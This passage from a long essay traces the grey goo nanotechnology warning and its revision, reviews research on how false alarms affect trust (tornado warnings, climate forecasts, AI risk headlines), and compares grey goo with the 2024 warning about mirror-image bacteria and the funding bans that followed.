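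The institute's work with Congress also suggests that it was not trying to bury the subject. According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Foresight's president Christine Peterson and Ray Kurzweil testified before the House Science Committee in April 2003 and later advised on amendments to the nanotechnology bill. The drafters used the institute's guidelines to write a clause in the House bill that asked for a study of self-replicating machines and their release into nature. Foresight had helped bring grey goo to the attention of Congress about a year before it announced that Drexler had calmed fears of it.

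Changes in design seem to explain what Phoenix and Drexler wrote, while the politics of 2003 and 2004 probably explain when they wrote it and how their institutions publicized it. It is harder to tell how much politics affected the article's emphasis. An author with no reputation to repair might have opened the same article by saying that someone could still build grey goo deliberately and that governments should outlaw it.

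### The Foresight guidelines

The reading Yudkowsky recommended was about a year old. In February 1999 the Foresight Institute and the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing held a weekend workshop in Monterey, California. The twelve participants included Drexler, Merkle, Peterson, Jacobstein and the law professor Glenn Reynolds. They wanted rules that nanotechnologists would adopt voluntarily, as biologists had adopted rules for recombinant DNA in the 1970s.

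The first development principle bears most directly on grey goo: "Artificial replicators must not be capable of replication in a natural, uncontrolled environment." The others turned safeguards such as Drexler's synthetic "vitamin" and Merkle's broadcast architecture into professional advice. They also advised designers to encrypt the blueprints, set termination dates, and build systems that leave an audit trail. Another proposal was cheaper insurance for companies that complied.

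Zyvex, where Merkle and Freitas worked, became the first corporate supporter in June 2000. Its president wanted funding agencies, including military ones, to require a pledge of compliance before paying for advanced research. The physicist Freeman Dyson had warned in 1972 that self-reproducing machines, used unwisely, offered "a rapid road to ecological disaster". He thought the rules were "a bit too cautious" but easy to relax later.

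After 2004 the guidelines changed along with Drexler's account. The early versions gave engineers rules for building replicators safely. The fourth version, which cites "Safe exponential manufacturing", told them to design manufacturing systems without replicators. It still described replicators as "theoretically feasible" and kept the rules for anyone who built one. Jacobstein's draft of April 2006 was more direct about deliberate misuse. He wrote that a determined and sophisticated group of terrorists could, with considerable difficulty, engineer replicators able to spread in nature, and that in the worst case these would be a weapon of mass destruction. The institute's document thus still included this part of the warning two years after the press releases, although the headlines had left it out.

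The fourth version also introduced scorecards on which researchers, companies and governments would rate themselves from 0 to 5 on each rule. The card for industry had eight rules and a top score of 40. Adding up points works for ordinary good practice but poorly for preventing catastrophes, because a company could ignore the rule against replicators able to live in nature and still score 35 by following the other seven perfectly.

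The comparison with recombinant DNA was also optimistic. Biologists in the 1970s were already doing the experiments that their guidelines covered, and the National Institutes of Health could withdraw grants from anyone who broke them. Privately funded laboratories often submitted their plans for review too. The Foresight Institute had no grants to withdraw and nobody was building replicators, so both the effectiveness of its guidelines and the danger itself remain untested.

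### How specialists in extinction risk rated it later

Bostrom's 2002 paper listed possible causes of sudden human extinction in rough order of probability, though he cautioned that the order was a starting point for discussion. He put the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first, above nuclear war and badly programmed superintelligence, and accidental grey goo sixth. So the distinction between misuse and accident, which newspapers reported as a reversal in 2004, was already familiar to people who studied extinction.

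In July 2008 Anders Sandberg and Bostrom, both at Oxford, asked participants at a conference on global catastrophic risks to estimate the chance of various disasters before 2100. The median estimate for extinction caused by nanotechnology weapons was 5 percent, the same as for superintelligent AI. For a nanotechnology accident it was 0.5 percent, half the figure for nuclear war. The respondents evidently shared Phoenix and Drexler's view that weapons were the larger danger, though many people would find even a 1-in-200 chance of extinction by accident alarming. Sandberg and Bostrom advised readers to treat the results with caution. The poll was informal, its respondents had chosen to attend a conference on catastrophes, and presumably few were experts on molecular machinery.

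Such estimates were also not independent of the people who had made the revision. Phoenix and his colleague Mike Treder wrote the chapter on nanotechnology in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, published by Oxford University Press in 2008. GiveWell's 2015 review, part of the work that became the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, had the same limitation, which its author, Nick Beckstead, stated openly. He had worked with Drexler at Oxford, and he explained that the review concentrated on Drexler's views because so few other people had worked on the subject.

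Beckstead interviewed five people, including two sceptical physicists, Richard Jones and Philip Moriarty. None thought Smalley's debate with Drexler had settled whether molecular manufacturing was feasible. Most found some form of it plausible in principle, but they disagreed about timing. Drexler and Phoenix thought a well-funded programme might succeed within a decade. Moriarty thought even building small particles atom by atom, without any prospect of mass production, might take 30 years. Adam Marblestone, a scientific adviser to the project, said in August 2014 that dangers such as grey goo were extremely unlikely to arise within ten years, and none has arisen since.

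Drexler told Beckstead that grey goo could not happen by accident. Jones doubted that anyone could make it for a long time, even deliberately. In his 2004 book *Soft Machines*, he argued that grey goo would have to be better adapted to the Earth than life is. Evolution is very good at finding solutions, and he would be very surprised if engineers could improve on them. His argument is a strong reason to expect the task to be hard, but a replicator would not need to be better than life in general. Rabbits were no better designed than Australia's native animals, yet they overran much of the continent because little there could control them.

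Ten years after he helped write the article that supposedly debunked grey goo, Phoenix answered that somebody would probably try to make it eventually, though he thought other dangers from molecular manufacturing would come much sooner. GiveWell concluded that grey goo would require deliberate design and that it was "highly uncertain" whether it was possible, but it did not rank the risks or estimate a probability.

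Nanotechnology received less attention in later assessments of existential risk. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next century at about 1 in 6. He gave separate figures for AI and engineered pandemics but included nanotechnology in "other anthropogenic risks", which together received 1 in 50. The Forecasting Research Institute's large 2022 tournament on extinction risks had separate questions about AI, nuclear weapons, and natural and engineered pathogens, but not about nanotechnology. Progress towards molecular manufacturing had been slow and other dangers had come to seem much closer, but no new finding about replicators explains the omission.

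## Studies of what happens to trust after a warning does not come true

No researcher seems to have asked people whether grey goo changed how they responded to later warnings. Psychologists, economists and political scientists have instead studied warnings that are easier to count, such as tornado alerts, predictions of climate catastrophe and headlines about AI.

A warning that does not come true might make people trust the next one less. While people are still repeating it, it might draw attention away from harms that are already happening. It might also leave people better prepared. These effects could all happen at once, and researchers who measure one learn little about the others.

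### Tornado warnings without a tornado

Forecasters worry about the cry-wolf effect, in which people who have sat through too many false alarms ignore the real one. Tornadoes are a good place to look for it, because the US National Weather Service records whether a tornado followed each of its warnings. It measures its accuracy with a simple ratio:

false-alarm ratio = false alarms ÷ all warnings issued

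Nationally, about three warnings in four have been false alarms.

Simmons and Sutter's *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009) compared tornado casualties across the United States from 1986 to 2004. Tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of warnings had been false alarms. Other things being equal, an increase of one standard deviation in that share (a typical amount of variation between areas) went with 12 to 29 percent more deaths and 14 to 32 percent more injuries.

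This is the most serious evidence for a cry-wolf effect, because it concerns deaths rather than opinions. But casualty records do not show who heard a warning or what they did about it. Areas with many false alarms may also differ from other areas in ways the economists' model did not account for.

Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, surveyed 804 residents of counties that had received a tornado warning, within a month of each storm, and compared their answers with each county's official false-alarm record. People in counties with more false alarms were less likely to have taken any protective action. In the study, a false-alarm ratio ten percentage points higher was associated with 18 percent lower odds of acting and 39 percent lower odds of taking shelter.

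The residents did not seem to know how common false alarms were in their area. Almost two-thirds rated their frequency as a 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale, although the true false alarm ratio was above 50 percent in most places. Once the researchers allowed for other factors, a county's actual false alarm record did not predict how frequent residents thought false alarms were. If false alarms had made these people less careful, they had not noticed it. Trainor and colleagues urged readers to treat the result with significant caution until somebody repeated it.

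A larger study did not find the same thing. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, ran four online surveys of 4,162 adults in twelve southeastern states in the summer of 2016. The false-alarm ratio in the participants' counties averaged 87 to 88 percent, but participants guessed 39 percent. Neither the true ratio nor the number of warnings in a county predicted whether people had taken protective action.

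A larger sample does not settle the matter, but chance alone is unlikely to explain the disagreement. The published significance levels imply that the southeastern data fit anything from a 6 percent fall to a 15 percent rise in the odds of acting for every ten-point increase in false alarms. The earlier survey fits a fall of between 7 and 28 percent, so the two ranges do not quite overlap. The gap might arise because the surveys covered different regions, or because the earlier one reached people soon after a particular storm, when they were more likely to remember what they had done.

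Lim and colleagues also found that people who thought false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to have protected themselves. Other researchers had found the opposite in 2017. People who follow the weather closely may both notice more false alarms and take warnings more seriously. If so, believing that false alarms are common would reflect how closely people pay attention and would not make them complacent.

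The effect is harder to find for other hazards. Trainor and colleagues cite a 1998 study by Dow and Cutter, who found that false alarms had no significant influence on whether people would evacuate for a later hurricane, and a 2006 study of floods with a similar result. By contrast, Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015), in *False Alarms and Missed Events*, linked both false alarms and tornadoes that arrived without a warning to lower trust in the National Weather Service and a weaker intention to respond next time.

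Forecasters can reduce false alarms by warning less often, but they then risk missing more tornadoes. As forecasters became more reluctant to issue warnings, they missed more storms and gave shorter notice, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*. Simmons and Sutter had estimated that false alarms and the length of notice affected casualties about equally, so they doubted that forecasters could save lives by improving one while worsening the other. Warning less often would be much worse for a catastrophe that nobody survives, because no one could adjust the threshold for warnings after missing it.

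### False alarms in the laboratory

Laboratory researchers can control how many false alarms each person receives. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) asked people to decide night after night whether to salt a town's roads. Participants saw a forecast of the overnight low, and some also received advice from a computer program. Salting cost money, as did leaving the roads untreated on a night when they froze.

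InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* describes an experiment with 354 participants. In the ordinary version, 29 of the program's 45 recommendations to salt roads were false alarms (64 percent). In another version, 38 of 56 were (68 percent). People who received more false alarms trusted the advice less, followed it less often and earned less. The researchers described this as the first controlled evidence of a significant cry-wolf effect in weather decisions, and said the effect was moderate in size.

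The effect was weaker in reverse. Lim and colleagues report that lowering the false-alarm ratio in the experiment did not significantly improve compliance. Telling people the probability of frost helped most, as the headline of the announcement indicates. Someone told there is a 30 percent chance of ice has no reason to feel deceived if the roads stay dry.

Neither Drexler nor Joy gave a probability for grey goo, so readers had to estimate it themselves, and anyone who took the warning as a prediction could reasonably think it had failed. A probability would have made the warning easier to judge, though in 1986 it would have been little more than a guess.

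Engineers who study alarms in workplaces and vehicles have seen a similar pattern. They usually set an alarm to go off at the slightest irregularity so that it misses nothing, but operators who hear too many false alarms react more slowly or stop responding, according to *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*. The evidence on drivers is mixed. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* cites simulator studies in which drivers complied about equally often whatever the rate of false alarms. In one study, false alarms helped in one way, because drivers who had learned to ignore an unreliable system suffered less when it failed to warn them of a real danger.

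All these experiments depend on repetition. A participant in the road-salting task makes dozens of decisions and learns the outcome of each, and an operator may hear many alarms in a shift. Most people who heard about grey goo heard about it once or twice and never learned of an outcome.

### Predictions with an expiry date

In *Apocalypse now?* (2021), Rode and Fischbeck of Carnegie Mellon University studied warnings much closer to grey goo in scale. They gathered 79 forecasts, made since 1970, that climate change would cause an apocalypse. By the end of 2020, 48 had passed their dates, and all 48 were wrong, according to *The risks of communicating extreme climate forecasts* (2021). Fischbeck was bothered as much by the forecasters' confidence as by their failure, because many had never admitted any uncertainty about the date.

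The researchers also found that forecasts that mentioned uncertainty had a smaller online presence, and that scientists mentioned uncertainty far more often than other people did. A reader who learns about climate change from the most widely shared predictions will therefore tend to see overconfident ones, and may blame scientists when those predictions fail. Rode recommended that forecasters first get smaller, shorter-term predictions right so that people will believe their large ones.

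Rode and Fischbeck point out that people can only ever observe apocalyptic forecasts failing, because if a forecast of human extinction came true, nobody would be left to record it. Survivors would therefore see an unbroken run of failures whether the forecasters were good or bad. This argument is weaker for climate forecasts, since most climate disasters would presumably leave plenty of people to record them, so the 48 misses do count against the people who made the predictions.

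It is less clear that the failed forecasts harmed anyone else's credibility. Rode and Fischbeck argue that extreme forecasts can be counterproductive, but they analysed only the forecasts. They did not test whether people who remembered a failed prediction were less willing to believe the next climate scientist. The tornado surveys give some reason to doubt this, since most people remembered far fewer false alarms than they had received. But newspapers and political opponents like to remind people of failed predictions of apocalypse, whereas a tornado false alarm is not news.

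Drexler gave no date for grey goo, so no deadline can pass that would prove his warning wrong. The closest thing to a dated warning is Joy's 20-year forecast for assemblers, which failed, though few people outside the field would have noticed the deadline pass.

### Scientists who doubt their own findings

Drexler publicly revised his own warning, whereas a tornado warning just expires. People might see his revision as honesty or as an admission that he had been wrong all along.

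Altenmüller, Nuding and Gollwitzer (2021), in *No harm in being self-corrective*, tested how people in Germany react to scientists who do something similar. In the first of two experiments, 337 people read an interview with a fictional psychologist about one of his past studies. In one version he said he now doubted his findings because of weaknesses in his methods, and in another he said he had no doubts. Readers of the self-critical version rated him higher on integrity and goodwill, and no lower on expertise or the credibility of his future work.

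This comparison can't show whether doubt earned him trust or certainty cost him trust. The second experiment therefore added a version in which the scientist said nothing either way. The average ratings from 288 people, on scales from 1 to 6, were:

| Rating of the scientist | Said he had no doubts | Said nothing about doubts | Said he had doubts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | 4.56 | 5.10 | 5.14 |
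| Integrity and goodwill | 4.23 | 4.79 | 5.00 |
| Credibility of his future research | 3.63 | 4.24 | 4.28 |

Admitting doubt made no significant difference compared with saying nothing, but insisting that the old findings were definite lowered the scientist's scores by about half a point on every measure.

If this applies to Drexler, his revision should not have damaged his own reputation much. He explained in 2004 that designs had moved on, which is close to Dr Romberg's explanation that he now understood his methods better. The reason given for a revision may affect how people judge it. Altenmüller and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which readers thought a science blogger less expert, though more honest, after he corrected an overstatement. They suggest that readers may have seen the overstatement as a careless mistake that could happen again. Somebody who knew of Drexler's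 revision only from a headline about slaying myths would not have learned of the improved designs, and could easily have judged him as those readers judged the blogger.

The sample and the topic are also reasons for caution. The researchers recruited participants through mailing lists and social networks, and in the second experiment nine in ten were students or graduates, so they are probably friendlier to scientific self-correction than most people. The fictional scientists studied the best size for a group, so nobody had worried, or lost money or a research grant, because of their findings. Smalley accused Drexler of frightening children, and people who had been frightened might be less forgiving.

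Scientists may be harsher judges, or may expect their colleagues to be. *The Reputational Consequences of Failed Replications and Wrongness Admission among Scientists* reported small effects on reputation, which the researchers believed were underestimates. They warned that scientists who fear for their reputations will hesitate to admit mistakes. Such hesitation would be harmful after a warning of catastrophe, because the people who know a scenario best are often the first to find its flaws.

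The experiments also did not test the case that matters most for later warnings, which is a different scientist giving a different warning. Participants rated only the scientist who had changed his mind. People might think better of Drexler for his candour and still conclude that frightening stories about new technology usually turn out to be wrong.

### Does a distant danger crowd out a present one?

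Drexler and others complained that grey goo distracted people from more serious problems, though the history of nanoparticle research offers little evidence that it did. Critics of warnings about human extinction from AI make the same complaint. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a *Nature* editorial that called such stories "fearmongering" and urged serious discussion of "actual risks" instead.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the charge in three online experiments with 10,800 people, most of them American and the rest British. Participants read five news headlines with short introductions about a possible AI catastrophe, present harms such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits, while a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of a single newspaper so that differences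 in tone would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

Reading about catastrophe made people rate AI as more capable of causing one, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. It did not consistently lower their concern about present harms, and raised it slightly on some measures. People rated present harms as more likely than catastrophic ones whatever they had read.

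The one hint of distraction came in the second experiment, where people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This result fell just short of the usual threshold for significance after the researchers corrected for testing many hypotheses. The third experiment, with 4,800 people, was partly an attempt to repeat it, but the rating was 0.11 points higher. The margin of error there allows for a fall of at most about 0.2 points, so the earlier result was probably a fluke or at least an overestimate.

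This is good evidence that a handful of headlines does not make readers forget present harms. It is much weaker evidence about people who distribute money and attention. A reader can worry about two things at once, but an editor choosing a front-page story or an official choosing which research to fund may have to leave something out. Newspapers did so when they turned the Prince of Wales's questions into headlines about grey goo. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people perceive AI, makes a similar point, citing an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

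### Preparing for the next warning

False alarms may also have a benefit, because people who take shelter get practice. In the survey of southeastern residents by Lim and colleagues, 49.5 percent agreed that after a false alarm they would be more likely to prepare for the next warning, and 57.9 percent that they would be more likely to listen and follow directions. People reported much more relief and gratitude after a false alarm than during the warning, and no more anger.

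But 44.3 percent of the same sample also agreed that they would be more critical of future warnings, and 38.3 percent that they would second-guess them. Some people must have agreed with both kinds of statement. They may have meant that they would take the next warning seriously but check it first, since 55 percent said they would look for more information before deciding what to do. Some respondents also tend to agree with whatever an interviewer suggests. These answers describe intentions, and people do not always accurately predict what they will do when a siren goes off.

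The survey by Trainor and colleagues offers firmer evidence that preparation matters. The odds of taking protective action were less than half as high for households without an emergency plan as for households with one. Cautious people may be more likely both to make plans and to take shelter, so the plan may not explain the whole difference. Still, if a false alarm prompts a family to decide where to go, they will already have a plan when a real tornado comes.

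Some plans of this kind remain from the grey goo warning, including the Foresight Institute's guidelines, Merkle's broadcast architecture and Freitas's proposals for surveillance. They may be useful if anyone comes close to building a replicator.

### Where grey goo differs

The cry-wolf effect is easiest to understand when people go to trouble over a false alarm, for example by spending an hour in a cellar, salting a road that never freezes or leaving home for a hurricane that turns away. Hardly anyone went to such trouble over grey goo, and most Americans knew little about nanotechnology, so a large loss of public trust is unlikely.

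The people most likely to have drawn a lesson from grey goo were scientists, officials and journalists who followed the subject closely. Some had seen it threaten their funding. Any who relied on the Royal Society's report would also have believed that Drexler had retracted his warning. A new warning has to convince these people first, but the tornado-county surveys and headline experiments were not designed to study them.

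People's opinion of grey goo may depend on whether they thought the warning was reasonable. When Trainor and colleagues asked people to define a false alarm, 41 percent described a justified warning about something that then did not happen as predicted. Another 35 percent described a warning given without good cause, through error or dishonesty. A chemist who thought assemblers were impossible would put grey goo in the second group, and would have little reason to trust the next such warning. Somebody who accepted Drexler's conditional argument might not call it a false alarm at all, because nobody has yet built the machine it was about.

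Existing trust may also affect how people remember past warnings. In the same survey, the more people trusted their local weather forecasters, the less frequent they thought false alarms were, whatever the record in their county. Likewise, people who already distrusted predictions of technological disaster may have remembered grey goo as proof that they were right. If so, the warning's withdrawal would have changed few minds.

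An experiment could separate these possibilities. Researchers could tell some members of a group of scientists and officials about an earlier warning from a different field, then give the whole group an unfamiliar one. Of those told about the earlier warning, some would read that experiments had refuted it, others that its author had revised it, and others that people had taken precautions in time. If withdrawn warnings reduce trust in later ones, the readers told of the revision should take the new warning less seriously than those told of no earlier warning. No published experiment seems to have made that comparison.

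## The warning about mirror-image bacteria since 2024

In December 2024, 38 scientists asked the world not to create bacteria out of mirror-image molecules, because such bacteria might spread across the planet and kill people, animals and plants. This warning can be compared directly with the one about grey goo, because both concern something that copies itself and that nobody has made. Like Drexler, some of the scientists had hoped that someone would build the thing they warned about.

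### Left-handed and right-handed molecules

Many molecules come in two versions that are mirror images of each other and, like a left and a right hand, cannot be turned to match. Chemists call these molecules chiral. Living things mostly use one version of each. They build DNA and RNA from "right-handed" units and proteins from "left-handed" ones, and nobody knows why. Other molecules, such as glycerol, are identical to their mirror images, and chemists call these achiral.

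A mirror bacterium would contain the mirror-image version of every chiral molecule in an ordinary bacterium. Its parts would fit together as well as the originals do, so it would live like an ordinary bacterium if it had achiral or mirror-image food. It would interact very differently with other life, because enzymes and immune cells usually recognise molecules by their shape.

Evolution could not produce mirror bacteria, because it works by small changes and would have to reverse everything at once. Their absence from nature is therefore no evidence that they would fail there.

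Mirror molecules are already used in drugs, which can last longer because the body's enzymes cannot easily break them down. One example is etelcalcetide, a drug for dialysis patients that consists almost entirely of right-handed amino acids, according to *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, an October 2026 opinion article in The Straits Times by academics at the National University of Singapore.

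### How the would-be builders became worried

Chemists reported the first mirror-image protein in 1992. In response, chemists at Purdue University pointed out that a mirror organism would be immune to attack by ordinary life, according to *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes, 2026) in MIT Technology Review. Synthetic biologists did not take this seriously because nobody was close to making such an organism.

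In February 2019 about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia to suggest bold projects to the US National Science Foundation, and mirror bacteria were a favourite. The foundation awarded $3 million that year to "design, construct, and safely deploy synthetic mirror cells", according to Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*. The biochemists Kate Adamala and Michael Kay were among those who hoped to help. John Glass, who builds synthetic cells at the J. Craig Venter Institute, later recalled that no immunologist or infectious disease specialist had attended the meeting.

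The same year, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy began funding Kevin Esvelt of MIT to study biological dangers, including mirror life. Esvelt grew alarmed, and in February 2022 he went to David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, hoping that Relman would find a mistake. Relman could not, and neither could the ecologists, microbiologists and immunologists he consulted. From late 2023 a growing group asked specialists to refute the claim that mirror cells would threaten human existence. Timothy Hand, an immunologist at the University of Pittsburgh, was unworried at first because the body can make antibodies against any shape. He changed his mind when he considered the steps that come before antibody production.

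Asking experts to refute a claim is a better test than asking them to endorse it. The result can still be biased, because specialists who remained unconvinced had little reason to join the group or sign its paper.

### What the scientists argued

Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) set out the argument in *Confronting risks of mirror life*, published in *Science* and accompanied by a separate 299-page technical report. They first considered whether mirror bacteria could feed themselves. Common bacteria such as *E. coli* grow well without chiral nutrients, so their mirror versions would too, and many natural environments, including the insides of animals, hold enough achiral nutrients. Genetic engineers could also enable mirror bacteria to digest ordinary glucose, which is chiral and abundant. According to the technical report, as quoted by IFLScience, mirror bacteria would grow on achiral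 food at the same rates as ordinary bacteria.

Bacteria constantly enter the body through small injuries and leaks in the skin, gut and lungs, and the immune system usually clears them. Macrophages, the cells that catch invaders, detect bacteria with receptors that depend on the handedness of molecules, so they might miss a mirror bacterium. Later defences could fail too. The body starts some of its most important antibody responses by cutting an invader's proteins into pieces and displaying them, but experiments show that mirror proteins resist cutting and do not reliably provoke antibodies. Mirror bacteria might therefore multiply inside many kinds of animal without special adaptation to them. Plants and invertebrates seem to have similar weaknesses, though biologists know less about their defences.

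Outdoors, viruses called bacteriophages, or phages, kill many bacteria. A phage reproduces by getting a cell to read the phage's genes, which a mirror cell could not do. Jack Szostak, a Nobel laureate who signed the paper, called mirror bacteria's resistance to phages "absolutely 100 percent sure" in Harvard Magazine's *The Dangers of Mirror Life* (2025). Many predators might also be unable to digest mirror bacteria, and most antibiotics that rival microbes produce might not work on them.

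Adamala and colleagues could not rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. Like Drexler and Joy, they gave no probability.

They also considered making mirror bacteria depend on chemicals that do not exist in nature, a safeguard very like Drexler's synthetic "vitamin". But evolution or human error could undo the dependence, and anyone with a contained mirror bacterium could remove its safeguards fairly easily. The nearest equivalent of Drexler's active shields would be mirror phages that infect the bacteria. According to the technical report, as quoted by Hanks in The Debrief, these would have "little realistic prospect" of preventing the harm.

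The scientists thought mirror bacteria were at least a decade away. Two of them later gave a range of 10 to 30 years in Think Global Health. The Scientist's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth* gives an estimated cost of about half a billion dollars. Chemists can make mirror DNA thousands of units long, but the smallest genome that has kept a laboratory bacterium growing has about 530,000 units. Other researchers are learning to assemble ordinary cells from lifeless parts. Once they succeed, the same method should work with mirror parts.

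Adamala and colleagues made these recommendations:

- Governments and institutions should not permit research that aims to create mirror organisms, and funders should refuse to pay for it.
- Nobody should make a complete mirror genome, or a set of mirror proteins large enough to build a cell.
- Authorities should consider monitoring purchases of the units that make up mirror DNA and RNA.

They wanted no new restrictions on making mirror molecules for research and medicine, and they thought most work on synthetic cells should continue. They also invited other scientists to prove them wrong.

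### Objections and replies

Andy Ellington, a biotechnologist at the University of Texas at Austin, argued that mirror bacteria would compete very badly with ordinary ones, according to Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*. Mirror bacteria could not eat most of the chiral food in the living world, which ordinary bacteria can. Adamala and colleagues agreed that this was a disadvantage but thought that escaping predators might outweigh it.

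The disagreement is over whether the bacteria would divide faster than they died. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ordinary bacteria in a pond divide once a day and die at the same rate, so their population holds steady. Mirror bacteria that divided half as often but died at a fifth of the rate would grow by 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 per day, doubling about every 2.3 days until food ran short. If they divided a tenth as often as ordinary bacteria, they would die out. Nobody can measure the real rates without making the bacteria, although researchers could study how much achiral food a pond contains.

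Other critics doubted that the immune system would be so helpless. Ornes reports the objection that some sugar chains called glycans occur naturally in both left- and right-handed forms, even in germs, and that the immune system can recognise both. This shows that handedness alone does not hide a molecule from the immune system. But a germ with a few reversed sugars also has many ordinary molecules that the immune system can recognise, and a mirror bacterium would have none. According to kz24.news' *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, a Russian-language article, British scientific advisers suggested that reversed molecules might also stop a bacterium from using some of the usual ways of infecting cells. Adamala and colleagues had partly anticipated this by arguing that a bacterium the body cannot clear may not need those methods.

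Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist at Westlake University in China who makes mirror molecules, said that mirror organisms lay "far beyond the reach of present-day science". The US Congressional Research Service (2025) reported that some researchers thought it unwise to call for moratoriums before anyone had established that mirror life was feasible. Adamala answered, in Zadeh's *The Doomsday Organism*, that if scientists wait until something happens, "it will already be too late".

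Her answer is persuasive if waiting could be fatal and little would be lost by stopping. Few people claim that mirror organisms would be very useful, since chemists can make mirror drugs in other ways. People disagree more about the steps towards making such organisms. Adamala would stop short of making mirror ribosomes, because she thinks the remaining steps would be fairly straightforward once those exist. Zhu wants to develop mirror ribosomes because they might produce medicines more efficiently than chemists can. The *Science* paper opposed making a full set of mirror proteins but did not name ribosomes, and it left room for disagreement about how much of a cell's machinery people may build.

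GMWatch, a group that campaigns against genetic modification, quoted a critic who thought scientists were discussing a distant hypothetical to avoid awkward questions about the origin of covid and about experiments that make germs more dangerous. People had similarly complained that talk of grey goo distracted from nanoparticles. In the case of mirror bacteria, the US government dealt with both subjects in one document.

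### Funders and governments respond

By April 2025, according to Zadeh, 96 experts from more than 20 countries had endorsed a call for rules to prevent the creation of mirror life. The signatories planned meetings that year in Paris, Manchester and Singapore. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and other large charities announced they would not fund research leading to a mirror microbe. UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium. In March 2026, the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board called the risks of self-replicating mirror life "extraordinarily high" in *Mirror Life* and proposed a global forum to agree on limits.

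The United States went further in July 2026, when the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) barred federal agencies from funding experiments that make a biological agent more dangerous in any of seven ways. A footnote adds the creation of mirror organisms to the list. Researchers who fail to report forbidden work can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. Wain-Hobson, a critic of risky experiments on viruses, called the footnote "excellent" in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (2026).

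The policy generally does not restrict purely computational research, and the government acknowledged that stopping privately funded work would require further legislation. The Chinese news site Huxiu reported in September, in *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), that no government had yet prohibited mirror-life research by law. Scientists and policy specialists met again in Singapore on 28 and 29 September to work on recommendations.

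The warning also came at a good time. Concern about laboratory leaks had grown since the covid pandemic, and a 2025 presidential order on dangerous pathogens had already required the policy, so officials could add mirror organisms to it in one line.

In 2026 researchers at the University of Minnesota reported that they had assembled a synthetic cell, nicknamed SpudCell, from non-living chemicals. It could copy its genome, grow and divide for a few generations. This suggests that the method needed to build a mirror bacterium is advancing, though SpudCell is neither a mirror cell nor fully alive.

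### Measured against grey goo

The two warnings differ most in their scientific evidence. Drexler had to argue by analogy with transistors that a machine nobody had designed could thrive outdoors, whereas a mirror bacterium would be a reversed copy of an organism that already does. Smalley's claim that the chemistry is impossible does not apply to it, nor does Phoenix and Drexler's argument that an efficient factory would lack the parts needed to survive in the wild. The physicist Richard Jones had objected that grey goo would have to be better adapted to the Earth than life is, but a mirror bacterium might only have to go unrecognized by the organisms that would normally kill it.

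Researchers can also test parts of the argument safely. For example, immunologists can expose cells to mirror proteins, which cannot reproduce. Similarly, toxicologists could test nanotubes, but not grey goo.

Adamala and colleagues published their technical analysis at the same time as their warning, whereas Freitas's estimate of how fast grey goo could spread came 14 years after Drexler's book.

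The two warnings are more alike in timing. Both came before anyone could build what they warned about, and their forecasts relied on guesses about future research. Joy expected assemblers by about 2020 and was wrong, and the estimate of 10 to 30 years for mirror bacteria could also be wrong. Stuart Newman, a cell biologist quoted by GMWatch, expected them in five years. Still, biologists can name the remaining steps toward mirror bacteria more fully than anyone ever could for assemblers.

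The people giving the two warnings also had different standing. Drexler was promoting a technology that most chemists doubted, and his warning threatened the funding of people who did not want to build it. The mirror-life group included 16 members of national academies and researchers who were asking for limits on their own field. They had less to gain from alarm than Drexler's critics thought he did. However, Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, had funded some of the early work and helps pay for the group's continuing campaign.

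The scientists' request was narrower than Joy's call to give up whole areas of knowledge, and closer to the moratorium that Freitas proposed. Merkle's objection that some people will evade a ban is weaker here for now, because hardly anyone could spend half a billion dollars on a forbidden bacterium without attracting attention. It will become stronger if the cost falls, as the UN board expects. The scientists also want to prevent anyone from making the first mirror bacterium, because others could then copy the method.

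Mirror life drew less public attention than grey goo but led to stronger official action. Grey goo produced headlines, a thriller and a clause in an American law calling for a study, but no binding rule on replicators. Laurie Zoloth, a bioethicist at the University of Chicago, expected an outcry over mirror life and told Zadeh that she was shocked "when nobody really noticed it". A US funding ban still followed within 20 months. Official action evidently did not require widespread fear, at least when scientists could brief officials directly.

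### Who mentioned grey goo

The comparison with grey goo seems to have played little part in the debate. Adamala and colleagues did not mention it in *Science*, and neither did Ornes, who looked for precedents in the Asilomar meeting of 1975 and the laboratory safety rules of the same decade. In a discussion of the technical report on the programmers' forum Hacker News, *Technical Report on Mirror Bacteria*, a commenter linked to an essay on mirror life headed "green goo", the ETC Group's old phrase. Other writers may have made the connection, since the coverage has been extensive.

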